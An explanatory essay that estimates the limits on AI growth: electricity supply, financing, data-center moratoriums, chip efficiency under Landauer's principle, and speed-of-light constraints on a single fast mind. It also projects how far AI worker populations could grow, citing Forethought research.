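Electricity supply could soon limit the growth of AI. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025, according to *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). By January 2026, the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15 million H100s. At 700 watts each, that many H100s would draw roughly 10 gigawatts before cooling, or about 0.3 percent of average world electricity use. If AI computing kept growing 3.3-fold a year and chips became no more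 efficient, AI would use about 30 percent of the world's electricity in under four years.

Electricity generation can't grow nearly that fast. Even in the investment boom Binder expects after human-level AI, it takes about four years to double and another two to double again. More efficient chips would delay the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expected the largest training runs to grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stopped them. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth it reports, that would take about six years, so the limit would arrive around 2031.

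Building is also slow because people have to agree to it. In July 2026, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas gave his own count of "several dozen counties" that had imposed moratoriums on data centers, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026). He supported those decisions, citing the centers' use of electricity and water and the few permanent jobs they bring.

Finance may also limit growth. Data centers worldwide may require $6.7 trillion, according to the IMF (2026). That is far more than the roughly $1 trillion a year that leading AI developers could be earning by the end of 2027. Investors therefore have to pay for much of the hardware long before they know whether they will recover the money. If they lose confidence, the economic loop can also run in reverse, with lower investment slowing progress and reducing revenue.

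Hardware growth is easier for outsiders to stop than software growth. A company could improve its software privately, but a chip factory needs suppliers in several countries. Forethought names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as places whose cooperation would matter. Binder doubts that refusals would hold for long, because a state or country that banned automated factories would see its neighbors get rich from them.

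### How much room is left?

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also estimate how far each loop could go before reaching a physical limit. They measure this in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power.

| Source of growth | Room left | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 13 orders of magnitude | How efficiently any machine could learn |
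| Better chips | About 6, of which 2 are possible with current kinds of chip | Energy needed to erase information |
| More chips, powered on Earth | About 5 | Sunlight reaching the planet |
| More chips, powered in space | 9 more | Total output of the sun |

The software estimate starts from human learning. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. If the first AI to match top researchers takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, it will be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think machines could improve on the brain by another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The total room for improvement is therefore 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

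Davidson and Houlden's simulations of a software explosion used a somewhat lower range of 6 to 16. Forethought lists what they think could make a machine a better learner than a brain:

| Possible improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant subjects | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times |
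| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share their thoughts directly | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these together gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They say that most of the entries involve a fair amount of guesswork.

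The largest entry comes from the Chinchilla rule for language models, which is to train on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, the brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. A person taking in one piece a second gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years. By this standard the brain is far too large for the amount of data it receives, and a much smaller network trained on more data could do equally well with about 30,000 times less computation.

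That would leave about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training. If this is divided as the rule recommends, it is enough for a network of about 500 million parameters. A honeybee's brain has around a billion synapses, so the ideal brain would be about that size and would learn for much longer than a human lifetime. Tillman said on Forethought's podcast that he doubts this estimate.

There is good reason to doubt this step. Researchers derived the rule from language models, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain could be completely different. Developers have also trained language models of about this size on far more data than the rule recommends, and none is nearly as capable as a person. Without this step, the estimate of 13 orders of magnitude would fall to between 8 and 12.

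A software gain of 13 orders of magnitude wouldn't multiply the number of AI workers by 10¹³. Davidson and Houlden's figures describe how much more capable a system could become with the same training computation, not how little computation a human-level mind could use. Better software can't reduce that amount below some minimum, which is more than a pocket calculator can provide.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

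The limit on chips is on firmer ground because it comes from physics. Under Landauer's principle, one joule can pay for erasing at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. A simple calculation with 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, which loses 8 bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill round this up to 10 to allow for the steps in between. Then

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

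Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so their energy efficiency could improve roughly 3-million-fold before reaching the limit. Matching a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second now takes 100 watts. At the limit it would take about 30 microwatts, and matching 200,000 brains would take around 7 watts, a third of what one human brain uses.

Nobody knows how to build chips like that. Epoch AI estimates that the current kind of chip could improve about 200-fold, and that the rest of the improvement would need different technology. But the principle applies only to calculations that discard information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backward, could in theory do better.

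The number of chips is limited by their power supply. AI's share of the world's electricity could grow about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could then raise the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase AI's power supply about 300,000-fold, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, so a 3,000-fold increase would mean capturing about a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Collecting the sun's whole output from space would multiply the supply by another billion.

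### Why a large mind has to wait

Energy limits the total amount of thinking, but the speed of light limits how fast a single mind can think if its parts are far apart. The fastest human nerve fibers carry signals at about 100 meters per second, so a signal can cross a 15-centimeter brain in 1.5 milliseconds. A mind that works a thousand times as fast and is equally well connected needs signals to cross it in 1.5 microseconds. Light travels

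300,000,000 meters per second × 0.0000015 seconds = 450 meters

in that time, so the mind could fill a large data center but not a city. At a million times human speed, it would have to fit within 45 centimeters.

A machine that collected all the sun's energy would be too large to think quickly as a single mind. If it surrounded the sun at Earth's distance, light would take about 17 minutes to cross it. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience that delay as nearly 12 days.

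Separate minds don't have this problem as long as they can work on their own between messages. The speed of light therefore limits the size of one fast mind much more tightly than the size of a population. But a very large population would have to divide its work into more independent pieces, and decisions that involved everyone would be slow.

### From hundreds of thousands to the ceiling

There is a limit to growth, but a population of hundreds of thousands is far below it. The table starts with 200,000 AI workers and shows how many there could be if their number grew in proportion to the available computing power. It assumes that software doesn't improve, and each row adds to the one above.

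| Change | AI workers |
|---|---|
| Today's chips and electricity | 200,000 |
| Best efficiency for current kinds of chip | 40 million |
| 100 times as much electricity for AI | 4 billion |
| Chips at Landauer's limit | 60 trillion |
| 3,000 times as much energy from sunlight on Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| All the sun's energy | 2 × 10²⁶ |

Only the last three rows require chips or power plants on a scale far beyond anything people have built. The first two changes alone would let the population grow 20,000-fold, to about half the number of people alive today. The bottom row is 21 orders of magnitude above the starting point, and would still be 15 orders of magnitude above it if the estimates for chips and energy were wrong by a factor of a million.

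The AI population could outgrow humanity long before it came close to these limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that existing trends would let the number of AIs grow about 25-fold a year, as efficiency rose tenfold and computing power 2.5-fold. At that rate, 100,000 expert-level AI researchers would outnumber the world's 10 million human researchers in about 17 months and its 8 billion people in three and a half years. In the paper's conservative scenario, where training runs can't get larger and no software loop takes off, the AIs' research effort grows fivefold a year. They would then match the human researchers in about three years and all of humanity in seven.

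Reaching the upper rows would take much longer. A 300,000-fold increase in the energy that AI uses is about 18 doublings, which would take about 18 years at the pace of Binder's automated economy. Forethought thinks much faster growth may be physically possible, since fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and nobody has designed a chip factory that can copy itself.
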